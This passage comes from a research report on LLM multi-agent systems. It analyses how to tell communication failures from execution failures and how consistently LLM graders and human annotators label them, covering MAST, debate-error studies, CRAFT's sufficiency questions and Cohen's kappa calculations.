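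When an agent only sends messages, identifying it as the one at fault doesn't show whether it got a fact wrong or left it out. A wrong fact calls for a better model, an omission for better instructions about what to share.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure where it is hard to tell even which agent was at fault. The user wanted a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted this requirement at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the violation became visible at step 19. A reader needs the exact instruction that the browsing agent received to tell whether the orchestrator failed to pass the requirement on or the browsing agent neglected it.

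### What the MAST categories count

MAST, the scheme from Cemri and colleagues, sorts errors by type instead of by agent, with 14 failure modes in three categories. Specification issues, such as repeating steps or disobeying the task's requirements, make up 41.8% of the errors they counted. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 36.9% and poor verification for 21.3%. People labelled the first traces, and OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest after its labels had agreed well with the human ones.

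The misalignment category sounds closest to communication failure. The table lists its six modes, the percentage of all errors each accounts for, and how each is classified under this report's definitions.

| Failure mode | Share | Communication or execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Action does not match the agent's reasoning | 13.98 | Execution if the action is a move, communication if it is a message |
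| Wrong assumption instead of a question | 11.65 | Depends on whether the messages were sufficient |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.15 | Either |
| Unexpected restart of the conversation | 2.33 | Either |
| Withholding information | 1.66 | Communication |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17 | Execution |

Only the last two modes clearly belong in one category, and together they account for 1.83% of the errors. It would therefore be wrong to cite either the 36.9% or the 1.66% for withheld information as the share of failures caused by communication.

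Cemri and colleagues' example of withholding shows how the failure modes overlap. An agent in charge of a phone app knew the correct format for a username but didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor never asked, and kept trying to log in with the wrong format. MAST has one mode for withholding information and another for failing to ask for it, but a grader that sees only the repeated failed logins might choose a third, step repetition.

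The small share for withheld information may also reflect the systems in the sample. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST traces come from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Agents that can read the same files have fewer chances to withhold anything. The paper lists failures for agents that keep private information and act for different people. Some of these have no counterpart in MAST, and the list has no equivalent for three MAST modes, including step repetition.

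### Telling a planner's fault from an executor's

Wang, Wu and colleagues come closer to the distinction with an ordered set of checks. A language model first divides the job into subtasks and describes what each should achieve. They call this description a "virtual oracle", but unlike the oracle in CRAFT, it has no access to the true solution. The model then looks for steps that deviate from the description and checks the input to each one. If the input was good but the result was bad, the fault is local to that step. If the input was already bad, the model traces the error back to where it began.

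For an agent that reads messages, a local fault is almost the same as an execution failure, except that the input includes everything the agent could read. A correct tool result can therefore make up for a poor message.

The checks include a rule for loops, in which a planner keeps giving instructions and an executor keeps failing. If the planner repeats essentially the same instruction after an error, the planner is responsible. If it makes real changes, such as trying a different tool, and the executor still fails, the executor is responsible.

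The rule is easy to apply to a log, and it would assign fault to the Directors in the CRAFT game where they asked three times for a block that could not come off. But it tests whether the planner adapted, not whether its instructions were sufficient. It would assign fault to the executor when a planner tried three new instructions that were all too vague to follow, and to the planner when it repeated a good instruction because the executor had ignored it.

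The method of Liao and colleagues includes a more direct question about loops, which requires its model to distinguish an ambiguous or incorrect instruction from a failure to carry out a valid one. This is nearly the distinction between communication and execution failures, but the method outputs only an agent and a step, and the Who&When scores don't show how often the model gets the distinction right.

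### Errors in failed and successful debates

Pitre and colleagues built a larger scheme from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarized each debate and proposed labels for what went wrong. Pitre and colleagues then merged these labels into six broad categories with finer types below them. A debate can have several labels, and the labels largely matched those of human annotators.

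Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and flawed group decisions in 83.4%. Communication failures appeared in 456 debates (14.2%), and "poor information sharing" in only 29 (0.9%). As with MAST, these low rates are partly due to the setting. In many of the debates, every agent had the same question and the same evidence, so the agents had little private information to share.

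Some communication failures also appear in other categories. One type under tool and evidence use, with 300 debates, covers results that agents either ignored or did not share. Ignoring a result is an execution failure, while not sharing it is a communication failure, and the count can't be split between them without going back to the debates.

To find out which errors matter, Pitre and colleagues compared these failed debates with the 500 successful ones. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, which averaged 2.4 errors each. The table shows the percentage of successful and failed debates with each kind of error.

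| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37 | 94 |
| Group decision | 51 | 93 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Communication | 35 | 18 |

Reasoning errors appear in about a third of the failed debates and are just as common in the successful ones, so their presence doesn't help predict whether a debate will fail. Someone who labelled only the failures would miss this and might conclude that better reasoning would prevent many of them. Some errors may still have caused failures while others were corrected in time, but a label that records only whether an error occurred can't distinguish the two.

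The row for communication looks even stranger, since these errors were about twice as common in successful debates. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to their prompts. The model was asked to explain the failure in failed debates, but for successful ones it was asked to list any errors without being told the outcome. It reported many minor problems under the second prompt that it had passed over under the first. Pitre and colleagues therefore advise readers to interpret only the large differences.

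The large differences are also problematic, because a recovery error means that the group did not find or keep the better-supported answer, which nearly describes failure itself. If a model's input shows that a debate failed, the model will naturally report a recovery error.

Another set of labels in the same study suggests that this matters a great deal. For a system that warns of errors in advance, Pitre and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect debate on each of 152 questions. A different model, given the same prompt but not the outcomes, labelled all 304 debates. It found premature consensus, where agents agree before checking the answer, in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes.

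The definitions differ slightly between the two sets, and the second also includes coding problems. Still, much of the 3.5-fold difference probably came from the failure-focused prompt, or from hard questions that led to both early agreement and wrong answers. A study of communication failures could avoid both problems by comparing successes and failures on the same questions and labelling them all with one prompt that hides the outcome.

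### Messages that nobody sent

An omission is especially hard to find in a transcript because there is no text to mark as wrong. In the TeamGym problem about fees, the member answered the question it was asked, and nothing in the conversation showed that three relevant facts were missing. Park and colleagues could see the omission because they had decided in advance which facts each member held and which the decision required.

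The formal definition of the decisive error doesn't handle omissions well either, because it requires a step at which the agent at fault acted. If an agent held a vital fact but never got a turn, the log contains no such step for that agent. The blame has to go to another agent's step, perhaps one where the coordinator should have called on the silent agent. If the protocol fixed the order of speakers, there may be no mistaken step at all, even though the run would have succeeded under a different protocol.

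Messages can also disappear between agents, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. If the log doesn't record agents' inputs, a lost message looks the same as one the recipient ignored, so a communication failure can be mistaken for an execution failure.

The counts of withheld information in MAST and in the debates are probably too low, because to notice that an agent never mentioned a fact in its input, a grader has to compare the input with the messages and also know that the decision depended on that fact. The phone agent's omission was visible because the trace showed that the agent had found the username format.

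## How do LLM graders judge whether the messages were sufficient?

In CRAFT, a program can check whether the Builder's move is on the oracle's list, but not whether a sentence such as "the middle and right of my bottom layer" pointed to a move on that list. The Builder may miss a move that a Director described clearly, or pick a correct move that no Director described. Identifying these cases requires reading the messages, and there were nearly 6,000 turns, so Nath and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

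### CRAFT's three graders

The model works through three separate lists of questions, and each list counts as one grader.

| Grader | What it judges | Input | Gets the oracle's moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial grounding | One Director's private reasoning | The reasoning, that Director's view of the target, the current board | Yes |
| Mind modeling | One Director's public message | The message, the reasoning behind it, the other Directors' messages, recent conversation | No |
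| Pragmatic sufficiency | All the messages of one turn together | The messages, the current board, the Builder's note explaining its move | Yes |

The seven spatial-grounding questions cover whether the Director knows the right thing, including whether it has found a block missing from its own wall, has the block's size and layer right, and reasons its way to a move on the oracle's list.

An LLM grader uses eight mind-modeling questions to judge how well the Director communicates. A good message adds new information, matches the Director's private reasoning, is specific enough to carry out, and focuses on what only that Director can see. Because this grader isn't given the oracle's moves, a message can do well on most of the questions even when the Director requests the wrong block.

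The pragmatic-sufficiency grader has six questions, numbered PS1 to PS6, and two of them bear directly on blame:

- **PS3:** Could a rational builder who read only these messages pick at least one correct move, without working out the target structure for itself?
- **PS6:** If the Builder did not make the correct move, was this mainly because the messages left too much out, rather than because of the mechanics of the move, such as a wrong layer or a missing second cell?

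"No" to PS3 means a communication failure. "Yes" to PS3 and "no" to PS6 on a failed turn means an execution failure.

The grader's score is the mean over its questions, counting each "yes" as 1, each "unclear" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0. A turn with four yeses, one "unclear" and one "no" scores 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. PS6 doesn't apply when the Builder made a correct move, so the mean then covers five questions. GPT-4o-mini grades everything three times and Nath and colleagues average the results, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. GPT-4o-mini also plays the Builder, so the grader may misread the same phrases as the agent it is judging.

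### How the questions sort one turn

On turn 8 of a game with DeepSeek-Lite directing, Directors 1 and 3 both asked for a large orange block across (0,1) and (0,2), the middle and right cells of the far row. Director 1 can't see either cell. The model probably copied this request, too, from the worked example in its instructions. The oracle's move was to place a small blue block, but the Builder placed a small orange one. A careful grader following the wording of the questions would probably answer as follows.

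| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PS1: Do the messages identify a place that needs work? | Yes | 1 |
| PS2: Do they give the colour and size of a correct move? | No | 0 |
| PS3: Could a rational builder pick a correct move from them? | No | 0 |
| PS4: Is the place unambiguous? | Yes | 1 |
| PS5: Did the Builder understand what the Directors meant? | No | 0 |
| PS6: Were underspecified messages mainly to blame? | Yes | 1 |

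PS3 and PS6 both correctly classify this as a communication failure, because no competent builder could infer a small blue block from a message describing a large orange one. Yet the turn scores 0.5 for sufficiency, which is above the average turn score for 10 of the 15 models.

One reason is that PS1 and PS4 reward precise wording even when the request is wrong. Another is that a "yes" on PS6 means the messages were at fault, but the published scoring rule counts it as a point toward sufficiency. If PS6 were reverse-scored, this turn would score 0.33.

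PS6 can also contradict PS3. In the Gemini-3-Flash turn described earlier, Director 3 asked for a small block and the Builder tried a large one without its second cell. The answer to PS3 should be "no", because nobody had described the large block on the oracle's list. But PS6 lists a missing second cell among the Builder's mechanical errors, so a grader could reasonably blame the Builder. PS3 takes precedence under the definitions used here.

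### What the graders found

Nath and colleagues compared turns where the Builder made a correct move with turns where it did not. Scores for reasoning and for individual messages were nearly the same in both groups, but sufficiency scores were much lower on the failed turns. They conclude that the sufficiency of the messages taken together, rather than the quality of each Director's work, separates success from failure.

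The scoring method may account for part of that difference. Suppose the first five answers on a turn are three yeses and two noes. If the Builder succeeds, the turn scores 0.6. If it fails, PS6 also counts, and a "no" lowers the score to 0.5 while a "yes" raises it to 0.67, although the messages are the same. PS5 is about the Builder's understanding, which will look worse on failed turns. The grader also reads the Builder's account of its move, which may indicate how the turn ended. Comparing turns on PS1 through PS4 alone would remove the first two problems.

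The comparison between models is more surprising. The table gives the two group averages and five of the models.

| Directors | Reasoning | Messages | Sufficiency | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier average | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.452 | 0.387 |
| Open-weight average | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.525 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.631 |
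| DeepSeek-Lite | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 0.285 |

Frontier models score higher than open-weight models on reasoning and on messages, but their teams build less. DeepSeek-Lite accounts for part of the reasoning gap, and without it the open-weight reasoning average rises to 0.732.

Across the 15 models, the overall message score correlates with progress at −0.603, while PS3 correlates with it at +0.666. PS3 still predicts progress after controlling for the message score, with a partial correlation of 0.628. Message length barely correlates with progress (0.046), so the better teams did not simply write more. With so few models, all of these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for PS3 could plausibly be from about 0.23 to 0.88.

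PS3 also correlates at −0.565 with the remove gap, which measures unnecessary removals. Nath and colleagues suggest that when the messages don't identify a correct move, the Builder places wrong blocks and the Directors spend later turns asking for their removal. This would be a second cause of over-removal, separate from Directors concentrating on what only they can see.

Nath and colleagues attribute the negative correlation between message scores and progress to the removals that higher-scoring messages ask for, but the mind-modeling questions may also reward the wrong thing. On one of them, a message scores lower if it repeats what another Director has just said. But the Builder's instructions are to act first on anything that two or more Directors agree on, so repetition lowers a Director's score while making the Builder more likely to follow the request. Consistent with this, novelty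 has the strongest published correlation with progress of any message question, at −0.619. Some of the negative relationship also comes from a single team, Gemini-3-Flash, which has the lowest message score and the most progress. Without it, the correlation between overall message score and progress weakens from −0.603 to about −0.50.

### Can bad reasoning produce sufficient messages?

DeepSeek-Lite has by far the lowest reasoning score, 0.142, and the highest sufficiency score, 0.617. These scores can both be accurate, because sufficient messages only have to match one of several correct moves, and a request copied from the prompt will sometimes do so by luck. The Builder made a correct move on 71% of DeepSeek-Lite's turns with a candidate available.

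Gemini-3-Flash's results are harder to explain. Its Builder made a correct move on 82% of such turns, the highest share of any team, but its sufficiency score of 0.356 is the lowest. If that score is right, the Builder often found correct moves that the messages had not identified, which was possible because every move on its list was correct.

Nath and colleagues counted how often the Builder credited each Director for a correct move, but discarded a credit if the Director's message was empty, cut off, a raw copy of the board data, or nearly identical to another Director's. They discarded 33.6% of the credits for DeepSeek-Lite and 21.3% for Gemini-3-Flash, the two highest shares. Although a duplicate message may still help the Builder, an empty one can't, so some of these teams' correct moves probably came from the list. If so, oracle adherence overstates how well they communicated.

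The six-question average is a poor summary of its most important question, PS3, which is closest to the definition of a communication failure. The average's correlation with progress, calculated from the published model averages, is about −0.14, compared with +0.666 for PS3 alone, so PS3 would be better reported by itself.

### What a grader should know

To answer PS3, a grader needs the correct moves but not what the Builder did. CRAFT supplies both in one prompt because PS5 and PS6 are about the Builder. Asking PS5 and PS6 in a separate call would keep the Builder's account out of the judgement about the messages.

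Pitre and colleagues had a similar problem when they labelled debates without revealing the outcomes. Their definition of a failed recovery after disagreement mentioned the correct final answer, so a grader could not apply it without knowing the outcome. They rewrote it to cover disagreements that the group never settled on substance, for example because it took a vote instead. The grader answers "present", "absent" or "uncertain" and must quote the transcript word for word, so that the existence of the evidence can be checked. Pitre and colleagues exclude the uncertain cases, which removed at most 5 of the 304 debates for any label.

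*AgentForesight* (2026) uses the opposite design to check labels for training data. The grader receives the correct answer, the agents' wrong answer and a proposed diagnosis. It judges whether the named step exists, contains a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest step to do so. This may be a reasonable way to check the diagnosis of a known failure. But the prompt can't be used on successful runs, so it would miss insufficient messages that happened to do no harm.

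Another option is to limit what the grader can report. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to flag suspicious steps. A grader that sees neither the reference answer nor the evaluator's verdict can then confirm only labels that the rules raised. This makes it harder for the grader to invent a failure. Interventions at suspicious steps repaired 20.15% of 536 failed runs in one attempt, whereas the best method that reran the whole task repaired 6.90% in up to three attempts.

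The drawback is that the grader can only find problems the rules cover. Luan and colleagues use four categories: violating a constraint, repeating steps without progress, leaving a runtime problem unresolved, and acting inconsistently with a plan. A vague message may fit none of these. The grader may then wrongly blame the agent that kept failing because of the message, rather than the agent that sent it.

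### When the grader cannot tell

CRAFT gives half a point for each "unclear" answer, so its scores mix the grader's uncertainty with quality. A turn graded "unclear" on all six questions scores 0.5, the same as a turn with three yeses and three noes.

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, treats "unknown" as a verdict in its own right. Let E be the available records of a run, and let W(E) be every complete run that could have produced them. For a rule such as "required information must reach the agent that needs it", the verdict is:

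- **Supported** if every run in W(E) breaks the rule.
- **Ruled out** if no run in W(E) breaks it.
- **Unknown** if some do and others don't.

Removing a record can only add runs to W(E), so it can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but never into the opposite verdict. If a grader reverses its verdict when given fewer records, at least one of the two verdicts was not supported by the records it had.

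Han also specifies which records can settle each question. To identify a missing delivery, the grader needs the receiving agent's actual input as well as the public transcript. In experiments with deliberately broken mechanisms, a language model given no examples identified 26% of the broken mechanisms from public outputs and 63% from internal records. Given the same records, the model often claimed more certainty than they justified when the prompt was general, but largely avoided this when the prompt stated the rules and the evidence required.

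For communication failures, this approach can establish whether information arrived, but not whether a delivered message was clear enough, so a question like PS3 is still necessary.

### When a program can replace the grader

Chu and Shen avoid the problem by restricting what agents can write. A sender chooses facts by their identifiers, and a program copies in the values, as in "E017=1". Another program can then list exactly which facts reached the reader.

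This was enough to find both kinds of failure in Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model. In one task, communication failed in 32 of 50 exchanges because an agent never told its partner which table entry it needed. The team still gave 35 correct answers, about the 34 expected if it knew 18 and guessed the other 32 with even odds. In another task, the reader received all the sensor readings but still produced three invalid predictions, which are execution failures.

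A program of this kind can confirm that the messages contained a known sufficient set of facts. It is less reliable at showing that the messages were insufficient, because Chu and Shen did not record every sufficient set, and the messages might have contained one they left out. The fixed format also rules out vague wording, which was one of the main problems in CRAFT.

TeamGym lies between the two. Park and colleagues know which facts each decision requires, but the agents write ordinary prose, so a language model has to judge whether a message states a given fact. This question is much narrower than PS3. It is easier to judge whether a message states that George received $5,012 than to imagine what a rational builder would do. They use a language model to grade the final decisions for only some kinds of problem. For other kinds, they compare the decision with a reference decision, or run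 software patches through the project's own checks.

CRAFT has no checklist of required facts, but an experiment could test PS3 more directly. Several strong models could read the messages and the board, then choose from a list that mixes correct moves with plausible wrong ones. Comparing their share of correct choices with and without the messages would show how much the messages helped them. This takes more model calls than asking a grader, but the models could no longer succeed by picking any move on the list.

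## How consistent are the graders' labels?

If one LLM grader attributes a failed turn to the messages and another attributes it to the Builder, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since two graders can make the same mistake, but a failure rate means little if it depends on the grader. It is easy to confuse a grader's agreement with itself when it repeats the task, its agreement with another model, and its agreement with people.

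### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items that two labellers label the same way. Chance alone can make it high. Two labellers who each say "yes" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept its own proportions of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means worse agreement than chance.

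*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) gives a real example, though with single models solving maths problems. Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages judged whether a model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The table counts their verdicts on 142 wrong answers.

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
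| Claude: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

1. They agree on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so pₒ = 0.507.
2. Claude says "yes" 66.2% of the time and the people 36.6%. By chance, both would say "yes" on 24.2% of the answers and "no" on 21.4%, so pₑ = 0.457.
3. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) ÷ (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

Kappa can also be modest when labellers almost always agree. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected existing annotations of software failures. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.59 because each accepted nearly 97% of the annotations, so chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the exact agreement and each labeller's share of "yes" answers.

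Weighted kappa is for answers that have an order. With linear weights, a disagreement between "yes" and "unclear" counts half as much as one between "yes" and "no".

Rank correlation compares the order in which two graders place the teams. Spearman's ρ is 1 if the orders are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose one grader finds the messages sufficient on 80%, 60% and 40% of three teams' turns, and another finds them sufficient on 40%, 30% and 20%. The rank correlation is 1, but the second grader reports far more communication failures, and the turns it approves might not be among those the first approves. A high rank correlation supports statements about which team communicates better, but not about how often a team fails or what went wrong on a given turn.

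### Repeating the grading

Nath and colleagues take the small standard errors of CRAFT's grader scores, averaged over three runs, as a sign that the graders are consistent, but a standard error also shrinks as the number of turns grows. A grader that answered the six sufficiency questions by coin toss on 400 turns would have a standard error of about 0.010, or 0.006 after averaging three runs. The published standard errors for sufficiency are between 0.005 and 0.015. The share of individual answers that stayed the same in all three runs would be a better measure of consistency, but Nath and colleagues do not report it.

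A grader that gives the same labels every time under one prompt may still give different labels under another. When Beesetty had Claude Sonnet 5 label the same maths transcripts under two sets of instructions, the resulting labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.197.

### GPT-4o-mini against GPT-4o

Nath and colleagues checked their graders by having GPT-4o, a larger model, regrade a sample of the games. The sample covered 600 Director turns for each of the first two graders and 295 for the third. The last column counts the questions on which the rank correlation was statistically significant.

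| Grader | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial grounding | 0.601 | 0.281 | 0.672 | 6 of 7 |
| Mind modeling | 0.678 | 0.403 | 0.528 | 5 of 8 |
| Pragmatic sufficiency | 0.827 | 0.503 | 0.412 | 2 of 6 |

The overall mind-modeling kappa may be a misprint. Every other overall figure is the average over that grader's questions, but the eight mind-modeling kappas average 0.315, which doesn't match the reported value.

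These kappas are low. Nath and colleagues argue that comparisons between Directors are still reliable because GPT-4o is stricter, answering "yes" less often, but the two models rank the Directors similarly. The results for the six sufficiency questions, which are closest to the definition of a communication failure, only partly support this argument.

| Question | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | p |
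|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS1: a place that needs work | 0.864 | 0.413 | 0.380 | 0.163 |
| PS2: colour and size of a correct move | 0.736 | 0.365 | 0.402 | 0.138 |
| PS3: enough for a rational builder | 0.780 | 0.413 | 0.555 | 0.032 |
| PS4: unambiguous place | 0.888 | 0.373 | 0.467 | 0.079 |
| PS5: Builder understood | 0.736 | 0.553 | 0.052 | 0.855 |
| PS6: messages mainly to blame | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.619 | 0.014 |

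On PS5, the graders agree fairly well about individual turns but rank the models in almost unrelated orders. This can happen when the models differ so little on a question that a few disagreements change their order.

The graders give different answers to PS3, the most important question, on about 65 of the 295 turns. The rank correlation is statistically significant, but with only 15 models its true value could be from near zero to above 0.8. The correlation of +0.666 between PS3 and building progress is based on GPT-4o-mini's answers, and it might be much weaker with GPT-4o's.

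A non-significant correlation doesn't show that the rankings differ. Each model contributed only about 20 turns to the sufficiency sample, and a larger sample might show better agreement. So far, the claim that the rankings are preserved has good support on some questions and little on others, such as whether a Director's reasoning matches a correct move (kappa = 0.139, rank correlation = 0.427, p = 0.113).

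Preserved rankings would also not be enough to support every conclusion Nath and colleagues draw. They find that reasoning and message scores barely differ between successful and failed turns, but random grading errors make such differences look smaller. Suppose the true scores are 70% on successful turns and 50% on failed ones. A grader that gives the opposite answer at random 30% of the time would report 58% and 50%. The two graders that found almost no difference also have the lowest kappas, so noise may partly explain the finding.

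Rank correlation is a better fit for the benchmark by In and colleagues because they wanted to rank models by how well each explains failures. They used GPT-5.1 to score the explanations, and the rankings stayed highly consistent when they replaced it with GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that people would agree with either. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the same prompt as Claude Sonnet 5 and agreed with it at a kappa of 0.333, but neither model's kappa with the native speakers was above 0.10. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also shared a prompt and come from the same company. Validation needs only a sample of the logs, though Nath and colleagues say the thousands of logs made human evaluation infeasible. At five minutes per turn, one person could label the same 295 turns in about 25 hours.

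### The near-perfect agreement on blame

The kappa of 0.898 on PS6 would be excellent for such a difficult question. But PS6 doesn't apply when the Builder made a correct move, and the graders should then answer "N/A". The published total of 1,770 pairs of answers is exactly 295 turns times six questions, so the calculation evidently includes those turns. The agreement on the remaining turns can be estimated as follows:

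1. Across all the games, the Builder made a correct move on 3,300 of 5,946 turns, or 55.5%. In a sample of 295, that would be about 164 turns where PS6 doesn't apply and 131 where it does.
2. An exact agreement of 0.956 means 282 matching answers and 13 disagreements.
3. Both graders see the correct moves and the Builder's account of its own move, so they should rarely disagree about whether the question applies. If all 13 disagreements are among the 131 applicable turns, the graders agree on 118 of them, or 90%.
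4. If both blame the messages on 90% of those turns, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (0.901 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.45.

The result depends heavily on the share of the graders' labels that are "yes". The last column treats "N/A" as a third label and includes all 295 turns.

| "Yes" answers from each grader | Chance agreement where PS6 applies | Kappa where PS6 applies | Kappa over all turns |
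|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.905 | −0.04 | 0.91 |

Kappa over all turns barely changes even when the graders' agreement about blame is no better than chance. A value near 0.9 therefore mostly reflects their ability to tell whether the Builder made a correct move, which the game log already records.

This estimate assumes that the sample has the same share of correct moves as the full set, that both graders use "N/A" correctly, that neither answers "unclear", and that they say "yes" equally often. Some of these assumptions are surely slightly wrong. For example, if a few of the 13 disagreements were about whether the question applied, agreement about blame would be higher than 90%. To settle this with their existing data, Nath and colleagues could use the game log to remove the turns where PS6 doesn't apply,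 then recalculate kappa on the rest.

### Agreement with people

The labels in MAST are much better validated. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 among three experts and 0.77 between the experts and the o1 grader.

The first figure, 0.88, comes from 15 traces and is the average for the final rounds. The experts labelled five traces at a time, discussed every disagreement and revised the definitions before the next round. So people can agree after working out the categories together, but newcomers with only the written definitions would probably agree less.

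With worked examples, the o1 grader's kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.77, and its accuracy was 94%. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 14 failure modes are absent from any given trace. The published precision and recall imply that always answering "absent" would be right about 84% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop the categories, but its introduction attributes this figure to the grader and a later section attributes it to human annotators.

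A kappa that pools 14 failure modes is also a poor measure of agreement on the rare ones, including the two that best match the distinction between communication and execution. In the latest version of the study, withheld information makes up 0.85% of the errors and ignored input 1.90%. The earlier figures were 1.66% and 0.17%, which made withheld information the more common of the two. A larger collection of traces may explain the reversal, but neither pair of figures is a firm basis for saying which failure is more common.

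*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST's categories to new failures and reports 87.5% agreement on each run's main label, alongside MAST's 0.77. The 87.5% is exact agreement, while the 0.77 is corrected for agreement by chance, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean more consistent labels.

The figures from Pitre and colleagues, none of which is a kappa, have the same problem. Three people labeled each of 200 failed debates. Their agreement was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the finer types, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of labels two people both chose, divided by the number that either chose). The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human labels, but these are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of human labels that the grader found with the share of the grader's labels that were right.

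The grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is a good result. Its F1 score can't be compared directly with the annotators' Jaccard scores, because F1 gives a higher number for the same overlap. For a single comparison, F1 = 2J ÷ (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the annotators' scores correspond to F1 scores of roughly 0.90 and 0.84.

Neither measure corrects for chance agreement, and a few categories apply to most failed debates. At the frequencies given earlier, a labeller could score an F1 of about 0.76 without reading any debates, by marking every failed one with recovery, group-decision and coordination errors. The grader's F1 of 0.91 is well above that, but communication errors are too rare in these debates to affect the pooled score much.

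Other studies better show how well people agree before they discuss their labels. For example, in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts checked a grader that assesses team communication in four stages. The table shows the result for the weakest stage, which involves spotting every invented value in a long transcript. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but work with more than two labellers.

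| Study | What people labelled | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Agent at fault | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | Step at fault | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 |
| Beesetty | Noticing a detail, then dropping it | Cohen's kappa | 0.66 |
| Luan and colleagues | Full set of failure categories | Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 |
| Luan and colleagues | Repetition or stalled progress | Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 |
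| *The Collaboration Tax* | Invented values | Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 |

Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed their differences until they agreed on every label, so the finished benchmark doesn't show their earlier disagreement. Luan and colleagues' three annotators all picked the same faulty step in 73.9% of 536 failures, and at least two agreed in 95.9%.

A grader can agree with experts' majority vote even when the experts often disagree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the grader's agreement with the majority vote on invented values was 0.707, much higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Some experts are stricter than others, and a majority vote evens this out.

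### Agreeing on failure but not on its cause

Graders agree much more on whether a run failed than on why. In *MAESTRO*, a test suite for multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models each system's final response, the correct answer and the same list of failure types. The models often agreed on success but disagreed on the type of failure. When a system replied that its tools could not answer the question, one model called this an empty answer and another called it a factual error. *MAESTRO* does not report a kappa, and its failure types describe the final response, not the communication between agents that led to it. Still, graders that disagree about a single sentence are unlikely to agree more about a long exchange between agents.

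In Beesetty's maths study, Claude Sonnet 5 and the native speakers agreed closely on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932), but hardly at all on whether the model had noticed a detail and dropped it (0.093). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659 on the dropped-detail question, so it was clear enough for people to answer fairly consistently.

The main problem was the prompt. Claude's original instructions had a broader definition and asked about several failure types at once. Beesetty then gave it the instructions written for people, which had a narrower definition, a worked example and a single question. Claude's kappa with the second group, on the 106 answers where both gave a definite verdict, rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost the level of agreement between people. A low kappa is therefore a reason to give the grader the annotators' instructions before giving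 up on the category or the model.

Faults in the task also cause some disagreements. In one maths problem, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that a group of puppies had spots. The correct answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. Across 32 attempts at two versions of this problem, Claude, with its original prompt, reported a dropped detail 27 times, while the two groups of people reported it 4 and 8 times. The models being graded could not have dropped a detail that the text didn't contain. Reading the cases where graders disagree can reveal faults like this, which agreement statistics would not identify.

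For teams of agents, the closest evidence comes from *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), in which two LLM graders labelled 360 runs. They agreed well on how information moved through the team; for example, they named the same round for when an agent first shared a piece of information in 87% of cases, and were within one round of each other in 95%. They agreed 80% of the time on whether wrong reasoning was to blame, but kappa was only 0.17. If both graders used this label equally often and in a minority of runs, each applied it to about 50 runs, but they both applied it to the same run in only about 14 cases.

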